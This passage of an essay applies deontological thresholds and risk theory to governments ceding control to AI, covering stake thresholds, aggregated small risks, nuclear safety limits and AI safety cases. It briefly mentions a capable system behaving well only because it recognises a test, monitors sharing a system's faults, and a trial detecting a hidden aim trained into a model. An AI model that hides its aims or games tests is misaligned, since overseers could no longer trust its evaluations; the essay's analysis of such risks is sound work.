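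A sliding threshold therefore suits control better, but it is hard to distinguish from the weighing view. Someone who weighed openly and counted the loss of control as equal to 5 million deaths would make the same choice about version 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be possible to show that a sliding threshold always gives the same answers as a kind of consequentialism in which agents give extra weight to the wrongs they commit themselves. An ordinary consequentialist alliance would cede its own control to stop two similar alliances from ceding theirs, while an alliance with *k* at 10 would do so to stop eleven but not nine.

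Saul Smilansky, in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003), argues that people who let consequences override a constraint are combining two theories and shouldn't call themselves deontologists. Cook replies that constraints still dominate a theory that requires something like fifty lives at stake to justify one killing, a figure the philosopher Thomas Nagel once suggested. Whatever the theory is called, the governments need to know whether anyone can defend the numbers.

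### Larry Alexander's objections

The best-known attack on Moore's position is *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) by Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher (not the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends handover). He objects that any number is arbitrary, a problem Sanchez also raised, and that a single extra life turns a grave wrong into something permissible, or even a duty. Deontologists usually hold that people aren't resources for others to use, but on the threshold view people seem to become resources once enough lives are at stake.

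He also thinks that thresholds have strange implications for cases near the threshold. In one of his cases, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages beside bombs, and the police may torture the terrorist's innocent mother only if at least 100 lives are at stake. They begin, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police must stop and let those 99 die. In another case, there are 99 hostages. The police lure a man in a wheelchair towards a bomb to bring the number up to 100, which allows them to torture the mother and save everyone, including the man.

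A government that wanted to hand power to an AI could use the same trick. If it were 50,000 lives short of the threshold, it could close some clinics so that more patients depended on the AI.

In a third case, the police torture the terrorist's brother as well as his sister, although saving 100 lives justifies torturing only one person. This suggests that each person wronged needs a separate justification. Version 2 takes control from a billion people to save 2 million, or from 500 people for every life saved. The agreement looks much less attractive when we ask whether saving one life justifies permanently taking away 500 people's share in governing their country than when we consider the total of 2 million lives saved.

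### Whether anyone can justify the line

Cook answers the hostage case by counting the stakes of the whole act. If the torture will save 100 people, it remains justified until all of them are safe. Luring the man is wrong because the police use him as a means of making the torture permissible. By the same reasoning, a government shouldn't count lives it has endangered in order to reach the threshold. This rule is sensible, but it would be hard to enforce against a government that had let its hospitals decline over ten years and blamed the budget.

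The sudden switch from wrong to duty is easier to deal with. Cook proposes a range instead of a single line. Killing one person might be forbidden when it saves fewer than 50, optional when it saves between 50 and 100, and required above that. Moore replies in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the more stringent obligation takes priority on both sides of the threshold. If the duty to rescue people grows with their number, the threshold is the point at which it overtakes the duty not to do wrong. The two duties are almost equally strong there, so it makes sense that one more life should decide the matter. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which is about which beings matter morally, similarly argues that a threshold can mark a moderate change instead of a radical one.

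None of this determines where the threshold is. Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines a series of 400 choices in which someone must decide whether to murder one person to save one other, then two, and so on up to 400. A threshold deontologist believes murder becomes right somewhere in the series. But nobody can give a good reason for choosing one point over the next, and the difference between right and wrong surely can't be arbitrary.

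People often reply that a wise person would use judgement, which Ellis calls "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless they can name the considerations to be judged. Calling the boundary vague, like the one between red and orange, doesn't help either. People broadly agree about which things are red, so an arbitrary point between the colours at least falls within a range that isn't arbitrary. In the murder series, a vague range of 7 to 20 is no better justified than one of 50 to 60.

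Ellis attributes the problem to the lack of a common scale. A judge can decide whether a driver was right to speed to hospital with a heart attack patient, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver was trying to save one. But if murder is wrong whatever its consequences, there is no obvious way to compare its wrongness with a number of deaths.

Cook would set the threshold by averaging people's considered intuitions, separately for each culture. Larry Alexander had already rejected this sort of answer. Even if almost everyone settled on 56, he said, he would want a deeper explanation. Averaging is even less convincing for control over AI, because hardly anyone has thought about how many lives would justify permanent AI rule, and a survey in San Francisco might give a very different figure from one in Lagos.

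Ellis's proposal to treat moral requirements as we treat laws is more promising. A law's aim sets a reasonable range within which lawmakers can choose a point arbitrarily. Most countries set the voting age at 18, for example, but democracy doesn't depend on choosing 18 rather than 17. If the aim of a ban on ceding control is to keep people able to correct their mistakes, the ban has no purpose when keeping it would leave nobody alive. It might also lapse if the alternative were the collapse of organised society. Two million deaths among a billion people over 20 years would fall far short of that.

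This gives a usable range only to someone who thinks the ban serves an aim. Anyone who thinks ceding control is wrong in itself still has to explain why the threshold falls in one range rather than another, and neither Moore nor Cook has done so. The complaint about people just below the line also still applies, but it is a weaker reason to become an absolutist, because absolutists would leave many more people to die.

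### Which benefits count

As Larry Alexander describes Moore's view, good consequences are especially likely to reach the threshold when they avert something horrible rather than make people quite well off. Saving the 2 million patients in version 2 could count as either. Their diseases already kill people, so a cure could be seen as a new benefit to the alliance rather than protection from a new disaster. But a death from a curable cancer is just as bad for the patient as a death from a bomb. The kind of loss seems a better test than whether the danger is new, and by that test saving the patients counts as averting something horrible, while raising incomes doesn't.

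The philosopher Samantha Brennan's account of thresholds supports this. In her account, a benefit counts only if the person who receives it has some minimum amount at stake, so preventing headaches, however many, could never justify murder. On this view, making everyone slightly richer would never help to justify ceding control. Cook disagrees, arguing that preventing a million headaches must be at least a weak reason for an act.

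Even if only lives count, a permanent agreement creates a problem for thresholds that torture does not. The AI saves 100,000 people a year, so it would pass a threshold of 100 million lives after 1,000 years, and any other fixed threshold given enough time. Thresholds for permanent acts therefore need a time limit, such as counting only the lives at stake within ten years, or a requirement that the danger be an emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allows political leaders to break the rules of war only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and horrifying. A pandemic about to kill half the population would meet this test. At current death rates, between 7 and 8 million of the alliance's citizens would die in an ordinary year, so 100,000 avoidable deaths are a serious health problem but not an emergency in Walzer's sense.

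### Who measures the stakes

A company that sells the AI will profit from a high estimate of its benefits. Ministers who want to announce a historic agreement will like that estimate too, though the company and the ministers may both be honest.

Honest mistakes alone can lead an alliance to sign an agreement that doesn't meet the threshold. Suppose ten alliances each consider an agreement like version 2, with a threshold of 2 million lives, but each agreement would save only 1 million. If each alliance has an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly doubling the figure, the chance that at least one signs is about 40 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, because the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic error.

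A government could reduce the problem by having people with no stake in the outcome make the estimate before anyone sets the threshold. But the best forecasts of what an AI could do for public health might come from an AI, possibly the same one. In that case, if nobody can check the forecasts, the system's own output will help determine whether it gets permanent power.

### Crossing a threshold that people can't restore

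Police who torture someone in an emergency can stop when the emergency ends. Constitutions likewise usually make emergency powers expire, and a Roman dictator normally served for no more than six months. But once the governments sign version 2, they can't reapply the constraint. A cheap new drug might later save most of the people the AI had been saving, leaving the AI to save only 1,000 a year. The stakes would then be far below the threshold, but citizens would still have no way to take control back.

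Cook says that if the terrorist stopped talking after the police had found fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. On the same reasoning, if a government signed an agreement to save 2 million lives and it saved only 1 million, the government would have been wrong to sign. It could not reverse the agreement or demand that the other million be saved.

A threshold can still work for a permanent transfer, but the permanence needs its own justification. The governments must show both that the AI would save 2 million people and that a 20-year agreement, which citizens could decline to renew, would fall disastrously short of that. This is very hard to believe for a health system. It is easier to imagine for a threat of extinction that only an AI with permanent authority could hold off, though a realistic example is difficult to give.

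### Firm rules and biased judgement

A threshold is useful only if officials can recognise the rare case that passes it. People who doubt that officials can do this may prefer a firm rule. They can draw on rule consequentialism, which judges rules by the results of people generally accepting them, and acts by whether they follow the best rules. A rule consequentialist can admit that ceding control might be right in some conceivable case and still want every government to follow a rule against it.

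Some writers on torture take this approach. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, rejects moral absolutism about torture but defends a strict legal ban. According to *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, the judge Richard Posner also wanted an outright ban because he thought any regular procedure for granting exceptions would lead to overuse. The essay gives the example of the Bush administration, which approved certain techniques at the highest levels for a few cases, after which their use spread.

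Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more general argument in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*. He recommended keeping certain rules even when there seems to be a good argument for breaking them. Someone who concludes that a normally terrible act is justified is often more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. A companion essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gives an evolutionary explanation. People may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, because those who believed it gained from having power.

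A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ceding control would be right in one of every 1,000 cases that governments consider, and that their advisers recognise 90 percent of those cases but also wrongly approve 5 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 cases, they would approve 90 correctly and 4,995 by mistake. Always refusing would then be better unless a missed opportunity was more than 55 times as bad as a mistaken transfer.

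The result depends on the advisers' error rate. If they wrongly approved only 1 in 10,000 of the bad cases, they would make about 10 mistakes for every 90 correct approvals. Judging each case would then be better unless a mistake was more than nine times as bad as a missed opportunity. Nobody has measured the real rate, because no society has faced this decision. A believer in firm rules should be willing to loosen them if judgement improved enough, whereas a believer in a side constraint would not.

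Yudkowsky's explanation also concerns people who seize power, whereas a minister who cedes control gives power away. The minister may still hope for a great deal of power through choosing the AI's aims. But other officials would lose their jobs and influence, so they may be biased towards refusing, and a firm rule would protect that bias. The better argument for the rule is that a government can never undo a mistaken transfer. It can reconsider a mistaken refusal the following year, though too late for the patients who died in the meantime.

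### The charge of rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule even when you know that breaking it would do more good. An obvious reply is that officials rarely know when breaking a rule would do more good. A firm rule also discourages lobbying, because a company has little reason to spend money persuading ministers who can't grant an exception.

These replies fail if the evidence is overwhelming. Suppose independent scientists, opposition parties and rival governments all agree that a pathogen will kill everyone within a month unless an AI takes permanent control. Biased judgement could hardly explain this agreement among people with opposing interests, so keeping the rule would be what Smart objected to.

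The rule consequentialist Brad Hooker avoids this result in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) by including a rule that tells people to prevent disasters even when they have to break other rules. That puts a threshold back into the policy, and it is as hard to locate as before. The advantage is that lawmakers can set it before any company makes them an offer.

Posner's solution was to keep the ban on torture and make unacknowledged exceptions in rare cases. Whatever its merits there, it can't work for ceding control to AI. An official who secretly tortures someone leaves the ban in place for everyone else, and a court may later punish the official. Ceding control would be a permanent change of government, which nobody could keep secret and no court would have the power to undo.

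A government could instead make its rule slow to change. In Sweden, parliament must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar requirement for ceding control would give independent experts time to check the estimates and voters a chance to remove ministers who had been carried away. This process would be too slow to respond to the pathogen, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to add an emergency exception that later governments might abuse. Version 2 doesn't require such an exception, because an alliance that expects to save 2 million people over 20 years can wait for an election.

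## Tiny probabilities of losing control

A slow amendment procedure suits version 2 of the alliance agreement, because everyone can see that the governments are giving control away. Version 1 might never trigger the procedure, since the governments take only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control. Most real decisions about AI resemble version 1. A hospital that buys a scheduling system gives the developer money to train a stronger one. A ministry that lets an AI agent into its computers may not be able to remove it. Both acts are very unlikely to end human control, but nobody can rule it out.

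Moral principles often come from cases where the outcomes are certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that in the usual trolley problem, one person will certainly die if the trolley turns and five will certainly die if it doesn't. A ban on killing the innocent doesn't settle whether an act with a minuscule chance of killing someone is permissible.

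"Never cede control" also doesn't say what probability of losing control breaks the rule, and both obvious answers fail. If any chance breaks it, the hospital is forbidden to buy its software. It might not be allowed to refuse the software either, since a country without AI could fall under the power of a country that has it. Huemer makes this point about promises. Anything you do today might break a promise you made and forgot, so if you must never risk breaking one, you may not do anything. If only certainty breaks the rule, it forbids almost nothing. Perhaps it doesn't forbid even version 2, because a 99.9 percent chance of permanent AI rule isn't certainty, and the AI might fail after 300 years and leave people in charge again.

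Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* cites the Bush administration's "one percent" doctrine, which held that even a minuscule risk of terrorism justified precautions. But invading a country or spying on citizens also creates small chances of disaster, so the doctrine can justify both acting and holding back.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The natural compromise is a risk threshold, such as 1 in 100,000, below which the constraint doesn't apply. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) contains the best-known test of this idea. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, but you can't tell whether he means to kill them or doesn't know they are there. If he means to kill them, you may shoot. If he doesn't know, he is innocent, and the kind of absolutist the paper discusses says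 you may not kill him, however many people it would save.

An absolutist who demands certainty that the skier is guilty will let the ten die if there is any doubt. One who lets you shoot unless you are certain he is innocent gives innocent skiers almost no protection. So the absolutist sets a limit, such as letting you shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5 percent. Huemer notes that many absolutists would let you shoot even an innocent skier who endangers others, so he prefers the example of a criminal court, which may never knowingly punish an innocent person but can never be certain of guilt.

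Any such limit looks arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how there could be nothing wrong with an act that has a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise when an act with a 28 percent chance is strictly forbidden. Ellis made a similar complaint about thresholds for the stakes, so someone who accepts both kinds of threshold has to defend two numbers.

Tarsney does find a reason for one particular limit. He asks, for every level of value, which option is more likely to do at least that well. If one option is never less likely to and sometimes more likely to, choosing the other would be irrational. He also assumes that keeping an absolute duty is the best possible outcome and breaking it the worst. Let *p* be the chance that signing an agreement would break the duty:

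- Signing gives the worst outcome with probability *p*, and otherwise saves 2 million lives.
- Refusing gives the best outcome with probability *p*, because the governments have then kept their duty, and otherwise saves nobody.

The chance of doing at least as well as saving 2 million lives is 1 − *p* for signing and *p* for refusing. At every other level, refusing has at least as high a chance, so once *p* reaches 0.5, refusing is the only rational choice. The derivation is sound, but a 50 percent limit is far too high for this purpose because it would not stop a government from accepting a 49 percent chance of permanent AI rule.

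Officials can also get round a limit by splitting the danger into smaller risks. The alliance's 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control might be made up of 1,000 separate ways of losing it, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. Each is far below a limit of 1 in 100,000, so officials who assessed them separately would find that none exceeded it. The limit has to apply to the total chance of losing control by any route.

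Even then, probability may not be all that matters. Martin Smith, who thinks people may ignore some very small risks, compares two ways of treating a friend's headache. You could drive to the pharmacy, with a minute chance of killing someone on the way, or take a pill from a pile of 10 million, one of which is poisoned. Most of us would hesitate over the pill but not the drive, even if the chance of a death were the same. Smith suggests measuring some risks by how abnormal the bad outcome would be. A fatal crash would be abnormal because it would need an explanation, such as a burst tyre. Picking the poisoned pill wouldn't need one, since it was as likely as picking any other.

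On this account, the alliance should ask what would have to go wrong for people to lose control. If it would take several failures in parts that engineers understand, the danger is like that of the drive. If training produces a treacherous system once in 10,000 attempts, for no reason anyone could have spotted, the danger is like that of the pill. Current AI training seems closer to the pill, because developers can't fully explain why a system ends up with the aims it has.

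### Ranking options by their chances

A believer in lexical priority can avoid setting a probability limit by letting any difference in risk decide, even if that means giving up 2 million lives over a one in a billion risk. Huemer argues that the believer has no good alternative. Suppose an act would certainly save many lives but might violate the higher value, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. There are only three possibilities. If the lives never count once that probability is above zero, the rule forbids nearly everything. If enough lives can justify any probability short of 1, the rule forbids nearly nothing. If there is a cut-off in between, it is arbitrary and causes further trouble when people repeat a risk.

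Huemer examines three ways to avoid this problem, one of which applies only to repeated risks. The first is to ban only what people intend, which would let the ministers sign version 1. But people can intend an act without knowing whether it is of the forbidden kind. A soldier may deliberately shoot a man who might be a civilian. Similarly, ministers might deliberately give an AI permanent power over the currency, unsure whether that amounts to power over the direction of society. They intend the transfer, so they still need to know how likely it must be to count as ceding control for the ban to apply.

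The last response is to limit the risk to each person. Huemer supposes a limit of 10 percent and a soldier who could end a war by any of three methods. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent. He could bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10 percent chance that all of them are innocent. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Shooting the man is the only method that exceeds the limit, which is absurd. A similar limit on losing control would let ten countries hold a lottery in which one of them came under permanent AI rule, because each citizen would face only a 10 percent risk.

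*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a way to keep the ranking but make it less sensitive to tiny risks. The proposal concerns rules inside AI systems, but a government could use the same arithmetic. It would multiply the size of a possible violation by its probability, round the result, and let other benefits decide between options that round to the same number. In version 1, a billion citizens face a 1 in 10,000 risk, which comes to 100,000 expected losses of self-government. That rounds to zero at the nearest million, so the alliance may sign. If all 8 billion people alive faced the same risk, the figure would be 800,000, which rounds to a million, and the ranking would forbid signing. This is better than a limit on probability alone, which treats the loss of a town and the loss of the world alike. However, someone still has to choose the rounding unit, and with a unit of one million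 the verdict changes at 500,000 expected losses.

Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite priority. If a certain violation of a constraint counts against an act with finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of violating it counts with weight *p* × *W*. He adds that *W* can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. This weighting has the same form as the break-even formula, except that *W* may include the wrong of ceding control as well as the harm it does. Anyone who accepts the weighting must also accept that some number of lives would justify version 2.

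### Capping the value of everything else

Someone can refuse version 2 for any number of lives and still accept small risks. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach use ordinary expected utility theory to defend the claim that saving one life is better than sparing any number of people a mild headache. They cap the total value of lesser goods. In Lee-Stronach's thesis *Morality Under Risk* (2018), a life is worth 10, and each headache cured adds less than the one before, with the total approaching 10 but never reaching it. Suppose that a donation to one charity has a 1 percent chance of saving a life, and the same donation to another will certainly cure thousands of headaches. The first has an expected value of 0.1 and the second about 5, so the donor should cure the headaches. If the first were certain to save the life, it would be worth 10, which is more than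 curing any number of headaches.

To apply this to AI, suppose control is worth 100 and all other benefits together are always worth less than 90. Losing control for certain is then never justified, because the other benefits can't add up to 100. A benefit of *b* justifies any risk below *b* ÷ 100. If the 2 million lives in the alliance example are worth 1, the alliance may accept any risk below 1 percent. The 1 in 10,000 chance in version 1 is an expected loss of only 0.01, so the alliance should sign in version 1 and refuse in version 2.

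Larger benefits justify much larger risks. Suppose that each further 2 million lives closes one ninetieth of the gap that remains below 90.

| Lives saved | Value | Highest acceptable risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 1% |
| 20 million | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 200 million | 61 | 61% |
| 2 billion | just under 90 | just under 90% |

Few people who say that control must never be traded would accept a 61 percent chance of losing it. They could lower the ceiling from 90 to 1, which would keep the acceptable risk below 1 percent whatever an AI could offer, but they would need a reason for choosing 1. Far below the ceiling, the method works the same way as the weighing view. If 2 million lives are worth 1 and control is worth 100, losing control is about as bad as 200 million deaths. A weigher would refuse version 1 only if losing control were worse than 20 billion deaths.

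The ceiling also makes some people's lives count for less. In the table, once the AI has saved 200 million people, the next 2 million add only a third as much as the first 2 million. Martin Smith makes this objection about headaches, and it is far more serious when applied to deaths. Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling with the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's principle that very small claims don't count against very large ones, so a headache is irrelevant when someone else's life is at stake. The principle is plausible, but a dying patient's claim to a cure isn't small compared with a citizen's claim to a share in government, so the argument for capping headaches doesn't support a cap on lives.

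It is also unclear when to start counting benefits. Lee-Stronach imagines a donor who has already cured many headaches and receives more money to give. If the earlier cures count, the next batch of cures is worth perhaps 0.001, and the donor should switch to the 1 percent chance of saving a life. If the count restarts with every choice, the donor can make the same gift worth more by paying in instalments. A government could likewise split one agreement with an AI company into separate contracts for cancer, heart disease and malaria, so that the count started from zero for each.

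Near the ceiling, extra benefits add little value. If an alliance already enjoys benefits worth 89.9, nothing can add more than 0.1, so it should turn down a cure for every disease if the cure adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk of losing control. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such theories timid. The opposite fault is recklessness, which means risking everything for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, think ceilings look more promising than infinite values but argue that ceilings pose "myriad problems".

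### Whether wrongness shrinks with probability

Huemer's solution and the ceiling both multiply the badness of a violation by its probability. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that many deontologists have no reason to do this. Consequentialists multiply because they aim to produce as much value as possible, but these deontologists aren't trying to maximize anything. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, making a statement that has a 30 percent chance of being a lie doesn't obviously show 30 percent as much disrespect as lying does.

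Tenenbaum argues that a change in the risk can change which act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts, and different rules apply to them. Tenenbaum drives badly and shoots far worse, and says that a passenger on a drive home might be more likely to die than a man Tenenbaum shot at from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting would count as endangering someone.

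This fits common judgements about AI quite well. Imagine two alliances that face the same 1 in 10,000 risk of losing control of an AI system. One has practised shutting the system down and running its hospitals without it. The other has never checked whether it can, and its risk is this low only by luck. The second is gambling with its citizens' self-government in a way the first isn't.

Tenenbaum also thinks that people often have a duty to find out. A host who must not serve meat to vegetarians should ask a guest whether she is one, rather than estimate the odds from her Texas upbringing. Likewise, ministers who don't know whether they can regain control of a system should test this before they sign. The evidence needed for knowledge may also rise with the stakes. The owner of a placid llama may know that it won't spit at a child, but may no longer count as knowing this after learning that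 llama spit would leave the child in agony for life. By that reasoning, ministers need very strong evidence to count as knowing that they could recover control.

This account's weakness is that it gives no clear verdict when the facts are known but some risk remains. Tenenbaum accepts that probability can affect whether an act is permissible, but says the line between endangering people and imposing a trivial risk is vague. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off. If Lazar is right, a deontologist can use numbers without becoming a consequentialist.

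### Numbers from nuclear safety

Safety regulators have had to choose numerical risk limits despite disagreement among philosophers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the core, and less than 1 in 100,000 of a large early release of radiation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used two limits for the risk of death that an industrial plant imposes on a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This approach combines a firm upper limit with a weighing of costs and benefits below it. The exact position of the lower limit matters less as a result, because operators already have to work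 on risks just above it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested in interviews that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. He reasons that extinction is far worse than a nuclear meltdown, so the limit should be far stricter than for nuclear plants. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. On that estimate, developers would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet Russell's limit. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control, just as Arthur Compton calculated the chance of destroying the Earth before the first nuclear test. According to a 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if that chance had been more than about three in a million.

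Russell's limit would rule out version 1 if it applied to permanent loss of control as well as extinction. A risk of 1 in 10,000 over 20 years is about 1 in 200,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit. If an agreement would save 2 million lives, the weighing view would support a limit that strict only if losing control were at least as bad as 10 trillion deaths. Someone might accept that figure if they expect humanity to last for millions of years, but not if they count only people now alive.

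### An argument in place of a number

The alternative is to require a strong case that people will keep control, without naming a probability. Vermeule explains that such precautionary rules put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new technology, just as a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Since the 1990s, Britain has required offshore oil operators to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with supporting evidence. The requirement followed the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

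Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to AI in 2024. In such a case, a developer might argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. A reviewer can then challenge each step of the argument, which is more useful than debating whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000.

But a safety case can also just confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

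Relying on an argument does not avoid numbers altogether either. Suppose that a safety case, if correct, shows that the risk is 1 in 100 million, but reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the risk given such a mistake is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Reviewers who approve a "strong" case have therefore accepted some risk, even if they don't write it down.

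### What anyone can estimate

Nuclear engineers can estimate small risks because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Even so, meltdowns have been more frequent than the American goal allows. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though four of the five were outside the United States.

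Nobody has data from which to estimate the probability of permanently losing control to AI, and testing can't easily replace such data. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million. The tests must also resemble real use, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises a test.

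Developers could instead multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If failures were independent, four safeguards that each fail one time in 10 would all fail one time in 10,000. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the system can defeat all four at once, perhaps because the AI that monitors it has the same faults, the overall risk is about 1 in 100.

Expert opinion is no more precise. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Current methods can identify some dangerous systems, but they can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. A real alliance would not know the probability that the example assumes.

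Better evidence could change that. Researchers can train a hidden aim into a system and count how often independent investigators find it. In a 2025 trial at Anthropic, three of four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but far below 9,999 in 10,000. Regulators could also collect reports of smaller, reversible losses of control, as aviation authorities do with near misses, and check whether they happened about as often as assessors had predicted.

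Whether a small risk of losing control breaks the constraint depends on why ceding control is wrong, so no experiment will settle it. If Locke is right that governments hold their power in trust, the rules for trustees are a sensible guide. A trustee may invest a fund in shares that could fall, but may not give the fund away. This suggests that governments may run some risks with control even though they may never cede it. But a prudent trustee also spreads the money so that no single failure can lose all of it. Version 1 is like accepting a tiny chance of losing the whole fund, and defenders of Locke's argument need to decide whether a trustee may ever do that.

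## Small risks that add up across many decisions

A trustee who accepts a tiny chance of losing the whole fund a thousand times may face a serious chance of losing it overall. Governments and companies will make many thousands of decisions about AI, so a risk limit that suits a single agreement can allow too much total risk when they apply it to each decision separately.

Suppose a rule permits any deployment of an AI system that has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human control. Companies then make 10,000 deployments, each with a chance of only 1 in 100,000. The chance that any one of them goes safely is 0.99999. If they are independent, the chance that they all do is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

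1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 percent.

Yet each deployment carried only a tenth of the risk the rule allowed. The combined risk passes 1 in 10,000 at the eleventh deployment. To keep it below that level across all 10,000 deployments, each one would need a risk of about 1 in 100 million.

### When failures are linked

Real deployments are seldom independent, because thousands of customers may use the same model. In every row of this table, each deployment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and the average number of failures is 0.1.

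| How failures are linked | Chance of at least one failure | Number of failures if any occur |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% | 1 |
| Independent | 9.5% | Usually 1 |
| Ten models, each with 1,000 deployments that fail together | 1 in 10,000 | Usually 1,000 |
| One model, whose deployments all fail together | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

If a single failure is enough to end human control everywhere, the total risk is much smaller when systems share flaws than when they fail independently. But people might be able to recover from 100 failures at once, though not from 1,000. Independent failures would then almost never end human control, and the case with ten models would be the most dangerous in the table. So regulators can't add up the risks until they know which systems share a model and how many failures people could recover from.

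### Two skiers

The skier case that Smith and Jackson use against absolutists has a second version in which, as Tarsney explains, two skiers on different paths each threaten a different group of ten people. Suppose each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent, and the limit is again 5 percent. Each shot is permitted on its own, but if you shoot both skiers, the chance that you kill an innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, which is over the limit.

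This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that becomes safe if you cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but explodes if you cut both, because you may cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one alone. Shooting one skier doesn't make shooting the other more dangerous, so the principle should apply.

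Huemer finds the same problem in reverse when a rule tells people to promote something. Suppose a government puts control over AI ahead of hospitals, but ignores any safety gain smaller than 1 in 10,000. Two backup systems would each cut the risk of losing control by 0.6 in 10,000. If the government considers them separately, it will reject both and fund hospitals, but if it considers them as a package, it will buy both, because together they cut the risk by 1.2 in 10,000.

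The weighing view largely avoids this. Suppose each of the 10,000 deployments saves 200 lives. A weigher approves any one of them if losing control would be less bad than 20 million deaths. All of them together save 2 million lives at a risk of 9.5 percent, so the weigher approves the whole set if losing control would be less bad than about 21 million deaths. The two thresholds differ slightly only because control can be lost just once, which makes the combined risk a little smaller than the sum of the individual risks.

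For absolutists the conflict is hard to escape. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that an absolutist theory can't do all of the following if it judges each act purely by that act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities:

- give a verdict on every act
- permit some risks of breaking the constraint
- forbid some acts that might not break it
- treat morally equivalent acts alike

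Risks that the theory permits individually can always add up to a risk that it forbids. One way to avoid this problem is to decide which description of the acts is correct, and so whether 10,000 deployments count as one act or as 10,000.

### Whether the replies work for a whole society

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to the skier argument in 2008 by assessing the risk to each skier separately. On their view, constraints protect individuals. Each skier can object if the risk that you will wrongly kill him is above 5 percent, but no one person faces the combined risk of 7.8 percent, so you may shoot both.

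Lee-Stronach answers with a patient who has three life-threatening conditions, each needing a different drug. If each drug has a 4 percent chance of harming her and the limit is 5 percent, a doctor may give any one of them. But if she takes all three, the chance that at least one harms her is 11.5 percent, and this time a single person bears all of the risk. Huemer makes the same objection but concedes that such cases are rarer than those where the risks fall on different people.

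Deployments that could end human control over a society normally threaten the same citizens each time, so each citizen faces the whole 9.5 percent risk. Lee-Stronach adds that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch have to deny that groups have rights of their own. This denial is awkward here, because self-determination is one of the more plausible examples of a right that belongs to a whole people.

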